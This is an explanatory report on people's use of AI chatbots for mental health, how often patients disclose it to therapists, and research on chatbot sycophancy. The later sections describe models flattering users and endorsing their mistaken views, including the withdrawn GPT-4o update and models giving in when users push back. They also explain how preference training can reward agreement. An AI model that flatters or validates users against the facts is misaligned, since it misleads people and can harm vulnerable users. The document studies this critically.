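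In the Netherlands, the mental health organisation MIND surveyed 771 adults who had or had once had a mental health condition. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of them had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints. Nearly 78% of the participants were women, which may have raised that figure, because women in the German clinic had about twice the odds that men had of having consulted a chatbot.

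The German figure deserves the most weight, because the clinic asked everyone who came, whether or not they already used AI. It suggests that around 30% of people in therapy have consulted a chatbot about their mental health at least once. Decrypt's 35% is close to that only by luck, since the survey it reported on measured something else.

### Why only 77% of psychologists had heard about it

If so many patients use chatbots, it is odd that 23% of the psychologists had not heard about it from any of theirs. Suppose that 40% of patients use a chatbot for their mental health, slightly more than in the Dutch survey, and that 36% of those tell their therapist, as Bernaerts and colleagues found among Belgian users who were in treatment. Then 14.4% of all patients are users whose therapist knows, and the share of psychologists with at least one among 30 patients should be

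1 − (1 − 0.144)^30 ≈ 99%.

Using the German rate of 31.6% instead gives 97%, and a rate of 24% still gives 93%. Nonresponse probably makes the discrepancy harder to explain, because it is more likely to have raised the 77% than lowered it.

Small caseloads alone could explain it. With nine or ten patients per psychologist, the same assumptions predict about 77%. Judging by its release, the APA did not require respondents to see patients full-time, and many psychologists also teach, do research or run services. But an average of nine or ten still seems low for the whole profession.

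Patients may also tell their therapists less often than the Belgian figure suggests. The Belgian respondents had answered public calls for people who used chatbots for mental health support, so they may be more willing than most users to discuss that use with a therapist. If 40% of patients use chatbots, the simple model produces 77% when only 12% of those users tell their therapist.

Uneven disclosure is at least as plausible, since some psychologists ask about AI and others don't. If 23% of psychologists hear nothing and about 19% of the other psychologists' patients tell them, the average across all patients is 14.4%, and 77% of psychologists have heard of at least one case. The survey of psychologists and the surveys of patients would then be consistent.

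The experience of Dan Sutelman, a clinical social worker in Massachusetts, fits that picture. He told the Boston radio station WBUR that about 20% of his clients bring up AI (*Many people now trust AI with their feelings*, 2026). That is over four times the 4.8% from the simple model. Sutelman sometimes has children use ChatGPT during sessions, so his clients have more reason than most to think he wants to hear about it. If 20% of every psychologist's patients brought up AI, practically all psychologists with 30 patients would have answered yes.

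Psychologists may also have forgotten some passing remarks. Each of these explanations would lower the figure, though no published data show by how much. The 4.8% estimates how many patients talked about AI and had psychologists who remembered it, under conditions that make it too low even for that. The number of patients who use AI is several times higher.

The 35% is even harder to convert into a number of patients. If 18% of patients consult a chatbot weekly and 36% of those tell their psychologist, 87% of psychologists with 30 patients should know of at least one weekly user. Only 35% reported having a patient who used AI as an "additional mental health professional". Some of the shortfall must come from the reasons above, but some probably comes from the label, since a psychologist may know that a patient talks to ChatGPT every week without considering it a professional.

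### How many adults use AI for mental health

For the general public, Scientific American cited a George Mason University survey, published in 2025, in which 54% of people across age groups used AI to manage stress, anxiety or mental health needs, and 15% did so daily. Other surveys have produced much lower numbers.

The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) is based on responses from 5,119 adults about a week earlier. Stade and colleagues, in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, surveyed adults in 2024 and matched their sample to the population by age, sex and race. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, recruited only people aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel.

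| Survey | What counted as use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Ever using chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
| KFF | Seeking information or advice about mental health from AI in the past year | 16% |
| Stade and colleagues | Using large language models for mental health | 24% |
| Ueda and colleagues | Discussing and managing mental health concerns with AI more than once a week | about a third |
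| George Mason University | Using AI to manage stress, anxiety or mental health needs | 54% |

Differences in wording explain part of the range. Someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a less stressful week could answer yes to George Mason's question and no to Pew's. The effect also appears within KFF's sample. KFF asked the 16% what they had used AI for, and those who had talked through personal concerns, as they might with a companion, made up 9% of all adults. That is close to Pew's 10% for emotional support, so the two polls agree quite well when the questions are similar.

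Estimates that use the same words can still measure different things. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, said at a January 2026 event that one in three people had used a chatbot for emotional support on "a broad definition", according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. The article also says 22% of adults have sought mental health advice from chatbots. Pew found less than half that share when it asked about emotional support.

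The surveys also cover different periods, but that doesn't explain their different results. More people should report any use in the past year than weekly use. But a third of the adults under 50 in Ueda and colleagues' survey used AI more than once a week, while in KFF's poll only 28% of those aged 18 to 29 and 18% of those aged 30 to 49 had used it for mental health at all in the past year. George Mason's 15% for daily use also nearly equals KFF's figure for any use in a year, so these surveys can't all be describing the same population.

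Rising use doesn't explain the gap between Stade and colleagues' 24% and KFF's 16% either, because the 24% dates from 2024, well before KFF's figure. Among American adolescents and young adults, use rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in about a year, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026).

A better explanation is how the researchers found their respondents. KFF started from random samples of addresses and phone numbers, interviewed some people by phone, and weighted the answers by traits that included how often people use the internet. People on a commercial panel have signed up to answer questions online, and they probably use chatbots more than the average adult does. Matching a sample by age, sex and race does not remove that difference. Ueda and colleagues warn that their results describe their own sample and are not national estimates.

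Some widely quoted figures are also percentages of AI users rather than of all adults. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a review that estimated that roughly 27% of users had turned to AI for mental health support. Bernaerts and colleagues note that the review found estimates among users ranging from 3% to 70%. If about half of American adults have used a chatbot, 27% of users is about 13% of adults, which lies between Pew's result and KFF's.

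The most credible range for American adults in early 2026 is 10% to 16%, with the higher figure including simple requests for information. Among adults under 30, the Pew Research Center found about 20% for emotional support, and KFF found 28% for information or advice. The rate is probably higher among people with mental health problems than the average for their age. After adjusting for other differences, Ueda and colleagues found that people in the online panel with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support compared with the others. A rate of about 30% among therapy patients is therefore compatible with 16% among all adults.

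Psychologists would never see many of the adults in these polls. Of the people in KFF's poll who had used AI for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional. Use was about twice as common among people without health insurance (30%) as among people with it (14%), and uninsured people are the least likely to be able to afford a therapist.

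## What do patients use chatbots for, and do they tell their therapists?

Patients in therapy often use chatbots for support between appointments. They vent after an argument, rehearse a difficult conversation, look up a symptom or a drug, or work on an exercise the therapist set. Most probably don't tell their therapist, judging by the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues.

### What patients do with a chatbot

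Kuang, Pope and Zhang interviewed 18 American psychotherapists in early 2025 for *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*. The therapists' clients used chatbots for journalling and therapy homework, and to practise conversations, organise their thoughts or diagnose their own symptoms. One client asked ChatGPT about an argument with his roommate and got the reply that he should apologise. His therapist said a client might be very angry with her for suggesting this, but has little reason to be angry with a computer. Another therapist found that clients who had gone through their symptoms with ChatGPT before an appointment were more comfortable discussing them, because the chat gave them somewhere to start.

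These stories are probably more positive than average. Therapists can describe only the chatbot use they have heard about, and a client who has made up with a roommate has more reason to mention ChatGPT than one who spent half the night asking it for reassurance. Half of the therapists also worried that clients might immerse themselves in a chatbot's advice and bypass therapy.

Patients can use chatbots to prepare for difficult conversations or to avoid them. Chatterjee (2026), in *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients*, reports that people ask chatbots how to approach a tough talk with a boss or a friend. A therapist writing in Psychiatric Times (2026) recommends role-playing such conversations with a chatbot, and also using one to find words for a feeling. But Vaile Wright of the APA gave Chatterjee the example of someone unhappy with their spouse who turns to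 a chatbot to avoid raising the problem at home. The messages might look much the same in both cases, so a therapist would need to find out whether the patient had the real conversation.

Patients describe more private uses. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom who had conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used large language models for support. Some asked ChatGPT to break a worry into steps. Others typed thoughts they found too stupid or embarrassing to say to anyone. A woman who had recently had a baby repeatedly went through her feelings with ChatGPT, wanting company more than a solution. One man, who remembered his therapist as "like a bloody cold fish", considered ChatGPT a friend.

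There is much less evidence that patients use chatbots to check what their therapist tells them. In the Belgian survey, the researchers categorized two people's written answers as "control mechanism", which may refer to this kind of checking.

### Additions to therapy and replacements for it

People can use ChatGPT in addition to therapy or instead of it. WBUR's *Our mental health in the hands of AI* (2025) describes Abhigna Yerabati, a 25-year-old in Indiana who told ChatGPT to act as her therapist and best friend and used it for 540 hours in about five months. She said she would see a human therapist if she had "infinite money". Her experience is evidence about people who can't afford therapy, a group the APA's survey did not cover.

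Some people intend to use a chatbot in place of a therapist only temporarily. A woman in Purohit and Heuer's study turned to ChatGPT during a family conflict because she faced a wait of four months or more for professional help. Another participant used Microsoft's Copilot while continuing with counselling and medication, which is much closer to the "additional mental health professional" in the APA's question.

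Using a chatbot alongside therapy can also start to displace therapy. Piatakhina Giré's *You, Your Therapist, and ChatGPT* describes a client, Lucy, who was ashamed of her writing and drafted a novel with ChatGPT's help. She joined a writing group but found it excruciating to be read by other people, and dropped out. She then went back to ChatGPT to finish the book, cancelling several therapy sessions while she did. She had not told ChatGPT about the shame either, and she and her therapist could discuss it only once she came back. Another client, Arina, used ChatGPT between weekly sessions because she could not afford more, and she brought the results to therapy. Both would count as patients with a second therapist, but only Lucy's chatbot use coincided with less therapy.

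Most of Purohit and Heuer's participants who discussed limits said a chatbot couldn't handle a crisis, and that they would want a human if they were suicidal or in despair. The researchers had excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so the interviews can't show whether people with those conditions agree.

### The Belgian survey

The fullest figures on how people use chatbots for mental health come from Bernaerts and colleagues, who surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public and 73 students between October 2025 and March 2026. Everyone in both groups had used a chatbot for mental health support. The researchers recruited the public through LinkedIn, notices at the end of newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures. The students were taking applied psychology and received course credit. Another 108 students agreed to take part but were excluded from the analysis because they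 had never used a chatbot in this way.

These are convenience samples of people who were easy to reach, so the percentages may not hold for Belgian chatbot users in general.

| What respondents reported | Public (276) | Students (73) |
|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | | |
| Personal concerns or issues | 82% | 77% |
| Situations in their social lives | 55% | 58% |
| Intimacy or sexuality | 20% | 21% |
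| Companionship, or to feel less lonely | 14% | 12% |
| **Reasons** | | |
| Always available | 70% | 63% |
| Feel well supported | 52% | 25% |
| Easier than talking to a real person | 38% | 47% |
| Use chatbots for everything | 38% | 29% |
| Free, or cheaper than professional help | 33% | 19% |
| Anonymous | 26% | 33% |
| **How often** | | |
| Daily | 16% | 0% |
| Weekly | 27% | 10% |
| Monthly | 36% | 22% |
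| Rarely | 22% | 68% |
| **Verdict** | | |
| Rather or very helpful | 80% | 53% |
| Had a negative experience | 11% | 4% |

Respondents could choose several topics and reasons. Cost came well behind availability in both groups, which makes sense for people who mostly had or had once had a therapist. Chatbots are available at two in the morning, when even a therapist with open appointments usually isn't. The 38% and 47% who found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person are more troubling for therapists, because longer hours would not change that.

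The public rated chatbots much more highly than the students did, probably in part because of how they were recruited. People who answered a magazine's call for chatbot users were likely to be keener on chatbots than students who took part for course credit and may have used one only a couple of times. The students were also training for a profession that competes with chatbots. Only 18% of them would recommend using one for mental health, compared with 45% of the public. Bernaerts and colleagues did not measure symptoms, so "helpful" means only that people thought the chatbots helped.

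ChatGPT was by far the most popular product, used by 87% of the public and 96% of the students. Nobody named the mental health chatbots Woebot or Wysa. That supports the suspicion that the APA's respondents were mostly hearing about general-purpose chatbots, though the survey was in Dutch and neither app is available in that language.

The researchers also adapted a measure of the working alliance, which is the bond between a therapist and a patient and their agreement on the goals of therapy. Respondents rated six statements about their chatbot from 1 to 7. The average rating was a little above the midpoint, at 4.9 among the public and 4.4 among the students. People who reported a stronger alliance tended to use chatbots more often, but the correlations were modest (0.26 and 0.36) and don't show whether the alliance leads to more use or the reverse.

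When they answered, 42% of the public and 29% of the students were in treatment. The table therefore mixes people who were adding a chatbot to therapy with a larger number who were not in therapy. Five people wrote that they used a chatbot as an add-on to professional help, and four wrote that it was better than professional help. One of those four reported getting more out of it than from "all the years of therapy combined".

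### How many tell their therapist

Of the 111 members of the public who were in treatment at the time, 71 (64%) had not told their therapist about their chatbot conversations. The margin of error from sampling alone is about nine percentage points either way, and the true margin is probably larger because the respondents were volunteers.

Among people whose treatment had ended, 88% had not told their therapist they used a chatbot. This is weak evidence of secrecy, because many of them may have finished therapy before they first tried one.

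The student figure has the same problem. Of the 42 students with current or past treatment, 35 (83%) had not told their therapist, but half of the 42 were no longer in treatment. Even if none of those 21 had told their therapist, at least 14 of the 21 students still in treatment (67%) had not either, which is close to the result for the public.

In a second European survey, for its November 2026 report, the therapy platform It's Complicated questioned 324 clients and people looking for therapy. Balick reports the result inconsistently, writing in the headline that six in ten clients don't tell their therapist that they use chatbots, but in the text that only six in ten have told. The headline is more likely to be right, because Balick also argues in the same sentence of the text that most clients are "flying under the radar". If so, the result is close to the Belgian one.

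The best-designed survey on disclosure covers young people, and its question was less direct. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They used a panel that the research organisation RAND builds from random samples of addresses, and 58% of those invited took part. The 19.2% figure for young Americans comes from this survey and counts anyone who had ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these users, 43% did so at least monthly and 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful.

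Most users (63.3%) had told no one, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. McBain and colleagues did not ask whether the young people were in therapy, or whether those who were had told their therapist. The 63.3% therefore doesn't confirm the Belgian 64%, because it may include young people without a therapist, whom the Belgian figure excludes.

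They did ask whether respondents had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months. Among those who had, 27.7% had used a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and where people lived, the odds of chatbot use were 1.89 times as high among those who had talked to a physician. Chatbot use is therefore not limited to young people whom health care has failed to reach. The most likely explanation is that people in distress look for help in several places at once.

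These numbers also imply a minimum share of patients who don't tell their physician about their chatbot use. About 30% of chatbot users had recently discussed their mental health with a physician, but only 16.4% had told an adult about using the chatbot. Even if all of those adults were physicians, nearly half of the users who spoke to a physician didn't mention the chatbot. The true share is surely higher, because many of the adults were parents and teachers. The estimate is rough, though, since only 54 people in the sample had both used a chatbot for advice and spoken to a physician.

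### Why patients keep quiet

Sentio, which trains marriage and family therapists, reports from its own research that some patients don't tell their therapists they use AI because they are ashamed, but more don't realise it is worth mentioning. This comparison needs independent confirmation, because neither Bernaerts and colleagues nor McBain and colleagues asked users why they had said nothing.

Evidence from general medicine suggests that embarrassment about mental health isn't the only reason patients don't mention using AI. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a survey of social media users in Poland, included 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit, and 82.5% of them answered "No" when asked about disclosure. The researchers did not confirm that the visits took place, so some of these people may have had no doctor to tell. Patients don't usually mention the websites they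 have read, either. The 68% of Belgian students who rarely used a chatbot for support may have had very little to report.

Fear of judgement is a better explanation for patients who use chatbots heavily or for sensitive subjects. In KIOS's *How are you using AI?* (2026), Tom Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says people often bring chatbots the things they can't discuss with others. The article's example is suicidal thoughts. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants had deliberately withheld information from his therapist and felt freer with ChatGPT. Another found it less embarrassing to raise sexual anxiety with Copilot than with a counsellor or doctor.

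Those two men were describing what they hid from professionals, which is different from hiding their chatbot use. But one can easily lead to the other, because a patient who mentions talking to ChatGPT can expect the therapist to ask what they talked about.

Patients may also guess, often correctly, that their therapist will disapprove. The man who used Copilot alongside counselling did tell his counsellor, who "wasn't very happy". He replied that it had helped him when he had nobody else. Nearly all the psychologists in the APA's survey had concerns about some patients' chatbot use, so his counsellor's reaction probably isn't unusual. The therapists Kuang and colleagues interviewed were more welcoming, and several had found a client's chat useful in a session. Patients can't know in advance how their therapist will react unless the therapist brings the subject up.

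Some patients would prefer to share more. One woman in Purohit and Heuer's study liked the idea of ChatGPT passing her thoughts on to her therapist, who would then know sooner how she was feeling.

### The chatbot as an "artificial third"

Some therapists think of the chatbot as a new party to the treatment. *The Artificial Third* (Haber, Levkovich and colleagues, 2024) named this idea, building on a long psychoanalytic tradition in which therapy is never only between two people. For Freud, the third was the father, who enters the relationship between mother and child. The psychoanalyst Thomas Ogden later wrote of an "analytic third", which patient and therapist create through their relationship. In these theories, the third both threatens the pair and makes their work possible.

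Haber and colleagues argue that generative AI turns this abstract third into something therapist and patient can talk with as well as about. They imagine a program that listens to a session and points out patterns in what the patient says, or one that plays the patient's inner critic so the patient can answer back while the therapist watches.

The situation is different when a patient talks to ChatGPT alone, because the therapist has no part in the conversation and may not know about it. All four originators of the term helped write the policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, which also applies the term to this private use. The brief describes the chatbot as a possible "rival" to the therapist but also as a source of information, because what patients ask of it can reveal what they feel is missing elsewhere. Balick accepts that AI has become a third presence in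 therapy but thinks it is the wrong kind in psychoanalytic terms.

Patients have always brought the opinions of a mother, a best friend or a self-help book to therapy, but a chatbot differs from these in ways that matter to a therapist. A chatbot, as Piatakhina Giré points out, has only what the patient types, often in the heat of the moment, while a friend may know the husband the patient is complaining about. A chatbot also leaves a transcript. Arina and another of Piatakhina Giré's clients share their screens to show her their chats, so she can read the exact advice they got, which is rarely possible with advice from a friend. The "artificial third" is a useful name for this arrangement, but it is a metaphor and can't be used to predict whether a particular patient's therapy will go better or worse.

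### What a therapist can miss

A therapist who doesn't know about the chatbot may misread the patient. *The Parallel Consultation*, a research review by Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), describes patients who arrive with a diagnosis, such as "ChatGPT says that I have bipolar disorder". Those patients name the source, but it is harder to interpret someone who has spent weeks discussing their moods with a chatbot and now describes them in the language of a symptom list without saying where it came from. A clinician could mistake this for an unusually clear history, when the chatbot's questions had shaped which experiences the patient noticed and which they left out.

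Therapists who don't know a patient is using a chatbot could also misjudge what is working. If a patient grows calmer over a month, the therapist may credit a new exercise when the patient has been getting reassurance from ChatGPT every night. The anxiety might return once the reassurance stops. And if a patient tells only the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the therapist may judge the risk low and plan the next appointment accordingly.

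Kahlon and colleagues are also concerned about trust. They argue that trust normally grows when a patient reveals something and the therapist responds well, and that a patient who confides in a chatbot instead gives the therapist no chance to respond. This is plausible, but Kuang and colleagues heard the opposite from the therapist whose clients spoke more freely after practising on ChatGPT. Those clients had told her about the practice, so both accounts could be right. The effect on trust may depend on whether patients tell their therapist about the chatbot conversations.

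Researchers have hardly begun to measure this. Kahlon and colleagues found very few studies that followed patients over time to see whether using AI changed their diagnosis or treatment. They cite a review of ten studies on language models and doctor-patient communication. Two of those studies measured trust, and neither did so over the long term. Kahlon and colleagues also found no validated set of questions for finding out whether patients have consulted AI, what advice they got and what they did as a result. Until clinicians routinely record this information, researchers will have trouble identifying which patients to compare.

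## Why do psychologists call the design of chatbots "antithetical" to therapy?

In Scientific American, Arthur Evans applied the word "antithetical" to "some of the features" of chatbots, while the article's subheading applied it to the design of AI as a whole. The subheading's claim is much broader, because a company can remove a bad feature and keep the product. Evans seems to hold the narrower view. He also said that psychologists are not opposed to building on the technology, although he saw nothing on the market that was safe or expert enough. Mitch Prinstein, the APA's senior science adviser, came closer to the subheading when he said that AI was "destined" not to provide what relationships need.

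The article contains four complaints about chatbots: they agree too readily, they seem human enough to create a false intimacy, they can be wrong while sounding trustworthy, and companies design commercial ones to keep people using them. The last comes from Marie Bragg, a psychologist at NYU Langone Health. The first complaint, sycophancy, has the most research behind it. It also fits the word "antithetical" best, because part of a therapist's job is to challenge a patient's views.

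### Support and challenge in therapy

Prinstein says chatbots lack "gentle friction". In cognitive behavioural therapy, one of the most common talking therapies, the therapist provides this by treating a distressing thought as a claim that the patient can test. Together they write the thought down, and the patient rates how strongly she believes it. They list the evidence for and against it and look for other explanations. The patient then predicts what will happen in a real situation, tries it, and rates the belief again. Therapists usually avoid simply telling the patient that the thought is wrong, because people tend to be more convinced by what they find out for themselves.

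Reassurance can get in the way of therapy. An anxious person who is told that everything is all right feels better within seconds, but the relief makes her more likely to ask again when the next doubt appears. She never finds out that the doubt would have faded without an answer. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder or health anxiety therefore often ask patients and their families to cut down on reassurance. An occasional kind word does no harm, but asking for reassurance can become a patient's main way of coping with uncertainty. In Psychiatric Times, Cohen, who runs a therapy practice, argues that patients should not turn to a chatbot for reassurance whenever they feel discomfort.

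Cohen also calls validation an important part of therapy, so a chatbot's support is not untherapeutic in itself. A therapist can accept that a patient is frightened without accepting the reason for the fear. The American Psychological Association's 2025 advisory similarly describes therapists as both supporting and challenging patients, depending on what is in the patient's interest.

### A friend who hasn't replied

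Suppose Maya, a patient with anxiety, messaged her friend Jess two days ago and has had no answer. Late at night, she asks whether the silence means Jess has rejected her. The table compares three invented replies to her question and what might follow from each.

| | Agreeing reply | Reassuring reply | Therapist's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Two days of silence tells you a lot. You deserve friends who make time for you." | "I'm sure she's just busy. She obviously cares about you." | "Two days is a long time when you're worried. What do you know, and what are you guessing?" |
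| Maya's belief that Jess has rejected her | Accepted | Dismissed | Left open |
| Evidence | None | None | Maya remembers that Jess once took four days to reply and then suggested dinner |
| Maya's mood that night | Hurt, but sure she is right | Relieved | Still uneasy, but less certain |
| Next step | She stops writing to Jess, or sends an angry message | She asks again when the doubt returns | She sends one friendly message and waits without asking anyone about it |
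| What she may learn | That people reject her | That asking brings relief | Whether her prediction was right, and that she can stand not knowing |

The agreeing and reassuring replies give Maya opposite answers, but both contain a claim about Jess's feelings that nobody in the conversation can check. The agreeing reply may even become true, because if Maya goes quiet or gets angry, Jess may well withdraw, and Maya will take that as proof.

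The therapist's approach is slower. Maya might say she is 80% sure Jess is rejecting her, then drop to 50% after remembering the earlier delay. She then predicts that Jess will ignore a second message and sends one to find out. If Jess really is ending the friendship, the reassuring reply would have been false, but the exercise is still useful because Maya will have learned the truth from Jess and coped with the wait.

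Researchers who measure sycophancy by counting how often a chatbot agrees with a user's stated beliefs would catch the agreeing reply but could miss the reassuring one, because it contradicts what Maya said. A company could therefore make its chatbot much less sycophantic by this measure, and the chatbot could still give an anxious patient as much reassurance as they ask for.

A chatbot can write something close to the therapist's reply. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the user pushed back. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A therapist would probably have asked a question before answering, but Opus 4.7 did turn the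 user's attention from the texts to the worry.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of reply people pick, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the chatbot will learn to agree.

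Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In a standard version of the method, the reward model sets its scores so that

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

In the idealised case, training then changes how often the chatbot gives each reply:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

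where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is how hard the developers push for high scores.

Suppose that, 60% of the time, people prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. The agreeing reply then scores higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A chatbot that agreed with the mistake 30% of the time before training will do so 39% of the time when β is 1, and 59% when β is 3. A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore turn a less common response into the usual one. The effect is much smaller if the chatbot rarely agreed with the mistake before training. Starting from 1%, it would reach only about 3% even when β is 3.

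Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this bias, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore make a chatbot either more or less sycophantic, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher.

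OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update and began withdrawing it within days.

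Human preference may not be the main cause, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, which makes its own chatbots, examined three collections of human choices between replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

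The results for mistaken claims about morality or relationships are more relevant to therapy than the averages. For these claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, but 2.3 points against agreement in a collection from paid annotators in five countries. The result depends heavily on whom a company asks, and Chatbot Arena's visitors, who vote on replies to their own messages, are more like ordinary users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these choices, so their small averages don't rule out the amplification that Shapira and colleagues described.

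Sycophancy can also arise when developers use an AI model instead of people to grade replies, as they sometimes do. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for "supportiveness", its rules rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised replies that challenged them. The researchers then trained a small model on similar rules for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The gap was largest, at six percentage points, for supportiveness, a quality most people would want in a mental health chatbot.

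The other source was information about the user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models. The profiles were synthetic, but a chatbot with memory of past conversations uses similar information. A patient who has confided in the same chatbot for months may therefore get more agreement than a new user who asks the same question.

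### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, then tested how endorsement affected people. People endorsed the action in 39% of 3,027 requests for personal advice. According to the published summary, the models did so 49% more often, which appears to mean percentage points and would put them at nearly 90%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) gives the example of someone who left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Forum members blamed the writer, but a model replied that leaving the rubbish was perfectly reasonable.

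In the main experiment, 800 American adults recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had set the chatbot either to endorse what the participant had done or to disapprove of it. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than those who talked to the disapproving one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. In an exploratory analysis of messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

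The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. In Maya's case, such a reply would be about what she deserves, not why Jess might be slow to answer.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves, but the experiments can't show how much. The "dependence" in the title means that participants said, after one conversation, that they were about 13% more likely to return to the endorsing chatbot with similar questions, which is far weaker than the reliance that would worry a psychologist.

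The participants were members of the public who might have been in the wrong, whereas many patients are too hard on themselves. Someone with depression may blame herself for an argument she didn't start, and a chatbot that told her she had done nothing wrong could be correct and still count as sycophantic by this measure. The experiments are good evidence that one-sided support can harden someone's position in a quarrel, but weaker evidence about how it affects these patients.

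### Sycophancy in everyday use and under pressure

Anthropic's study gives a better idea of how often Claude is sycophantic in everyday use. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and used an automatic classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked for advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationship questions made up only 12% of the 38,000 conversations, but at that rate they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

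The 9% is not comparable with the 51% from the Reddit posts, because Cheng and colleagues chose cases where the writer was in the wrong, and most people asking Claude for guidance presumably weren't. Anthropic also had one Claude model judge the others and checked only a small subset of its judgements by hand.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. People pushed back most often about relationships. An anxious patient may push back without meaning to, by answering every alternative explanation with another reason to worry. Anthropic trained its next models on practice conversations built from the kinds of pushback it had seen. It then tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as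 Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, since it changed other things at the same time.

Newer models from several companies still give in when users keep pressing them. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user hold ten-message conversations with eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In 390 of the scenarios, the user pressed for agreement or praise that the facts didn't justify, and the models, with ordinary settings, were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of these. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so these rates are much higher than users would see in everyday conversations. Nearly all the failures came after the chatbot's first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them.

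Pulipaka and colleagues used another 110 scenarios to test whether the models acknowledged what users had said about their feelings. They ran the models with ordinary instructions, with instructions to put accuracy first, and, for four models, with instructions to be both accurate and warm. The table gives the failure rates for two of the models.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold or dismissive | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: cold or dismissive |
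|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A few paragraphs of instructions removed most of the sycophancy, which is evidence against the idea that agreement is built into chatbots. But a chatbot that corrects Maya's reasoning and ignores her distress is no closer to therapy than one that agrees with her. The instructions for accuracy and warmth mostly avoided this problem. However, Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned those instructions to their own test, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

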